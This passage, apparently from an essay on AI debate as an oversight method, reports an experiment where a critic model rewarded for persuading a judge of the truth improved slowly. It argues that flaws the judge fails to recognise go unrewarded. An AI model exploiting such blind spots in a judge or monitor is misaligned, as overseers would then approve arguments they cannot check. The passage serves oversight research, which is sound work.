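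Debaters might learn slowly even from a perfect signal. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solver was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly. When they trained the same model to judge the solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so its main difficulty was probably persuading the judge. They suggest that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. An opponent rewarded for exposing circular arguments could face the same difficulty, because it gets no reward for finding a circle that the judge doesn't recognise.
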